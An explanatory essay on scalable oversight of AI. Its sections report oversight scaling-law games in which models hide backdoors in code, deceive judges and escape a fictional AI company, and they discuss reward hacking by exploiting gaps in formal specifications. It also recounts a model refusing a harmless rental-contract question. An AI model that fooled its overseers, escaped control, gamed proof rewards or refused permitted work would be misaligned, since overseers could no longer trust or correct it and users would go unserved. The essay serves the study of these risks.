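In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, describes a similar problem in the board game Go. A model trained only to beat one opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that work on that opponent but loses badly to a strong player. Irving, once a decent amateur, noticed the same effect in his own play after too many games against much weaker people.

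Go programs became far better than any person because the rules determine who won and a program can play against copies of itself that improve as it does. No person has to judge whether a move was good. The success of game-playing programs is therefore weak evidence that people can train superhuman systems in fields where a person has to judge the work.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger student did not overoptimize more. This is the best evidence against expecting overoptimization to grow as the gap widens, though they tested only two sizes of student.

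More of these differences bias the results toward optimism than toward pessimism. The count alone doesn't show how much to discount the results, since one good remedy could outweigh several small biases. It would be more useful to measure directly how oversight changes as the gap between supervisor and student widens.

### Scaling laws for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, attempted such a measurement with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players. If the overseer has a rating of $E_G$ and the system it oversees has a rating of $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

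$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. If the overseer is 400 points behind, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. At 800 points behind, it is 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight. They rated how well each model played each role separately, then compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. A 400-point gap in general ratings means that people would prefer the stronger model's reply about 91% of the time.

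A higher general rating doesn't always make a model better at a game. Engels and colleagues expect skill to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise, then level off once it plays perfectly. They found this pattern in a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21, so once a model has learned this strategy, greater general capability can't improve its play.

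The table shows the four oversight games and the predicted chance that oversight succeeds when the system is 400 general points above the first overseer.

| Game | The system's aim | The overseer's aim | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Eliminate villagers without being identified | Identify the culprit through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win the judge over to an assigned answer | Pick the right answer | 51.7% |
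| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program that passes its tests | Flag the program as suspicious | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

The predicted success is poor in all four games. The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who picked at random would score 50%. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US limit for nuclear reactors of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation.

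The games differed in which side benefited from greater general ability. In debate and the wargame, greater ability raised the overseer's win rate but not the adversary's. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the villagers improved faster. In the programming game, the system hiding the fault improved faster than the overseer looking for it, but only because stronger models were more likely to write a program that passed its tests and failed on the input they had chosen. Once a program met those conditions, the overseer caught the fault about as often whichever model had written it.

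### Overseeing in several steps

The predictions in the table allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Whether splitting the gap into more steps helps depends on which side the game favours. Suppose an overseer and an adversary with the same general rating are evenly matched, and each point of general rating is worth one point in the game. One step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, so both succeed only about 6% of the time. Now suppose the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage. One step across the whole gap then succeeds 50% of the time. Two smaller steps succeed 76% of the time each, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three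 steps, the chance that all succeed is 56%, so two steps are best.

Developers should therefore try to design checks that favour the overseer before adding more layers of oversight. Debate with verified quotations does this, because reading a quoted line is much easier than finding it.

The predictions depend heavily on extrapolation. In the programming game, even the strongest adversaries didn't do much better than 50% against the weakest overseers. A prediction of 10% success for the overseer is well outside the observed range, and comes from assuming that skill keeps rising along the same straight lines. That prediction is too low if the adversaries' skill levels off first, and too high if the overseers' skill does.

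Multiplying the chances also treats the steps as independent. The overall chance is higher than the product if the same factors tend to make every step succeed, and lower if a small mistake at one step makes the next overseer worse. More fundamentally, the calculation assumes that once an overseer wins, the stronger model can be trusted to oversee the next one, but catching a model in a game of Mafia doesn't change what it will do afterwards.

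The adversaries also deceived only because they were instructed to, and the wargame was a role-play in which another language model decided whether the system had escaped. The percentages are best read as a demonstration of how to calculate the risk. The finding that the effect of a wider gap depends on the game is more likely to hold up, and it matches the mixed trends in the weak-to-strong experiments.

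Even a method that usually works can fail if developers have to rely on it repeatedly. With a 10% chance of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure passes 50% at the seventh use.

### When the experts are the weaker side

In some fields, people already supervise work that they can't reliably match. *TheoPhysEval*, an October 2026 test of AI on theoretical physics problems, marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

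This affects how to read scores near the top of any test. If an answer key has 5 mistakes in 100 questions, a student that gets everything right scores 95, and one that has learned to reproduce the key's mistakes scores 100. PGR has the same problem, because the key serves as ground truth both for scoring the student and for training the ceiling model.

The physics results are partly encouraging because a disagreement over a calculation shows experts where to look, so they can correct their own mistakes even if they couldn't have found the answer unaided. But disagreement only exposes mistakes that the model and the expert don't share. If both make the same wrong assumption, the model's answer matches the answer key and nobody has a reason to check it again.

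Mathematics offers a stronger check. When a theorem and its proof are written in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can confirm that every step follows from the rules. Checking a proof this way doesn't take the ability needed to find it, so a wider gap in ability doesn't weaken the check. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, hopes to use this to automate theoretical research on AI safety, because proof checkers can provide a reward for a model without human judgement.

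People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. If someone writes it formally but forgets to exclude zero, a model can disprove the statement with $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$. The checker will correctly accept the disproof, although it shows nothing about Fermat's theorem.

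A shop owner might ask for a proof that a program never deletes a saved order. A program that never saves any orders would satisfy this. This gap is easy to spot, but a formal description of a whole program may run to many pages, where gaps are harder to spot. Training a model to produce accepted proofs would reward it for finding such gaps, so supervisors who use formal checking have to check the statement being proved instead of the proof. That is usually a large improvement, since the statement is much shorter. Formal checking helps least where nobody can write down what they want.

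Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in November 2026 of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. We would expect this difference if progress depends on reliable rewards. It would also make success in mathematics a poor guide to how well people can supervise open-ended work.

Irving expects a smaller gap. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that models already learn from their own critiques of less verifiable work, and that companies can keep getting good data for more kinds of task. He expects open-ended abilities to lag, but not by years, and regrets that nobody publishes clear curves comparing progress on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Such curves would be hard to produce, because measuring progress on open-ended tasks requires judging the work well, and that ability is in doubt.

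### Mistakes in the research itself

Developers hope that AI systems will do much of the research needed to make stronger systems safe, with each generation helping to produce the evidence that the next can be trusted. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if the AIs doing the research are not scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims).

Researchers can't safely measure what matters most, which is how an untested system behaves where it could do serious harm. They instead measure proxies, such as how honestly the system answers test questions, and then judge what the results imply about its behaviour elsewhere. Tests in realistic simulations can narrow the difference between the proxy and real use, but a system may still behave differently once it has real power.

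Combining the results of sound, properly hedged studies can still produce a badly wrong estimate of the overall risk if the studies share an assumption. Suppose ten studies would put the risk at 1 in 10,000 if their possible errors were unrelated, and that without the studies the risk would be 30%. If all ten rely on one assumption about how AI systems work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the risk is at least 10% of 30%, or 3%, which is 300 times the first estimate.

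Shared assumptions mislead human researchers too, so the argument also needs a reason to expect AI research to be worse. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons, some with stronger evidence than others.

Fairly good evidence supports the claim that AI researchers will make more correlated mistakes. Copies of one model share everything they have learned, and Hossain and colleagues found strongly correlated errors even among judges from different companies. It is less clear how much worse the problem is than in a human field where everyone has read the same papers, because nobody has measured both in the same way.

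Two findings also support the claim that the remaining mistakes will be hard to see. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, reviewers caught fewer of the wrong solutions when stronger models wrote them, and training against simple tests produced programs whose faults people missed more often. But both findings come from questions with definite answers, not judgements about what a body of research means.

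A third claim is that AI systems will make alien mistakes, which people won't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Alien mistakes could be either harder or easier to catch than familiar ones. Reviewers are worst at catching mistakes they would have made themselves, and they wouldn't have made these. Some will look absurd to anyone who sees them. The dangerous mistakes are those that are both unfamiliar and buried where nobody looks, and the volume of AI research makes these more likely.

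Bowkis and colleagues argue that the usual way of correcting science won't work in time. Physicists eventually gave up the luminiferous aether because later experiments contradicted it, but a mistaken safety estimate could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This argument is convincing for a system that could do irreversible damage, but less so for the generations before it, whose failures can expose bad assumptions while people can still correct them. Developers learned of such assumptions from both of the recent incidents in which models took unintended actions on outside systems. How much these early failures help prevent dangerous ones depends on whether the two are similar.

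The argument therefore establishes that a confident and wrong assessment is possible without any scheming. It doesn't establish how likely one is.

Researchers could learn more by testing the process on questions whose answers are known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, and checking whether they reach the right conclusions. In another proposed test, one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers, and another team looks for them with AI assistance. This would show which errors survive review, although deliberately hidden errors may differ from unintended ones.

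They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could read properly. The agent would earn a high score if another agent could predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. This would give people less to read, but if all the original papers share a false assumption, a faithful condensation will contain it too.

### The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Irving

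Irving debated scalable oversight in August 2026 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records that, early in the debate, Yudkowsky proposed that current human institutions, or any much like them, could not align superintelligence, and Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

Irving does not find the current evidence reassuring, so their disagreement has another cause. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified mathematical setting, that the oversight methods now in use would keep working for a superintelligent system. Even the theorems about prover-estimator debate, which he helped prove, hold only under strong assumptions.

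The best argument for Yudkowsky's side is that the decisive evidence comes from models that did most of their learning on tasks people could supervise, as all models so far have. Irving shares this concern. He recalls that DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but readily wrote racist poems when its developers also trained it to write poetry. Developers usually fix such failures by noticing them and adding training data, which stops working when people can't recognise the failure.

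One reply is that more capable models generalise better, so a modern system wouldn't need separate lessons for prose and verse. Irving accepts that generalisation improves but doesn't think developers should rely on it. He had recently asked Claude Fable an ordinary question about his rental contract, and it refused because it mistook the request for a cyberattack.

Debate experiments have a similar limitation. According to Irving, current models can argue back and forth for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops sharply, while people can keep up a debate for hours. So the experiments provide little evidence about long debates between systems that can sustain them. Researchers first saw obfuscated arguments when people debated physics problems in experiments, after several simpler flaws had been fixed. A method can look sound in tests with today's models because those models aren't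 capable enough to exploit its main flaw.

Another common objection to debate is that a debater capable enough to be useful might win unfairly, such as by manipulating the judge or tampering with the scoring, and better rules of argument wouldn't prevent that. The objection is strongest if training produces systems that try to win by any available means. People can argue skilfully without doing this, and we don't know how often trained debaters would do it.

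Irving's best point is that success may not require getting everything right in advance. A model that is close enough to behaving well may help supervise its successor so that the successor comes closer still. Suppose 5% of a model's judgements are seriously wrong, and each generation has 0.8 times the error rate of the one before. After ten generations the rate is about 0.5%. If the multiplier is 1.2 instead, the rate reaches 31%. Small improvements in a training method could then determine which outcome occurs, so research on such methods would be very valuable.

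The pessimist replies that nobody knows whether the factor is above or below 1, or whether it will stay there once people can no longer check the judgements. Irving also concedes this, and he thinks some training methods may lead to bad behaviour however carefully developers begin. But he rejects the conclusion that the problem is intractable. Resolution plans to look for obstacles in mathematical models of superintelligent systems, and to design small experiments in which an expected obstacle appears early, instead of only testing the strongest models available.

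Other researchers also think well of current systems but have serious doubts about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) calls most current language models pretty well aligned but is very worried about the future. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help for a few more generations of models. Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and the remaining hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves. That depends on people being able to tell a real solution from a convincing mistake.

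Experiments could at least measure Irving's factor at levels where people know the answers. The chains of chess models come closest to doing this, since each model taught a slightly stronger one and the final students kept improving. But those models only had to choose a move. A chain would be more informative if each model judged the next model's open-ended work and experts checked a hidden sample at every step to see whether the errors were shrinking or growing.
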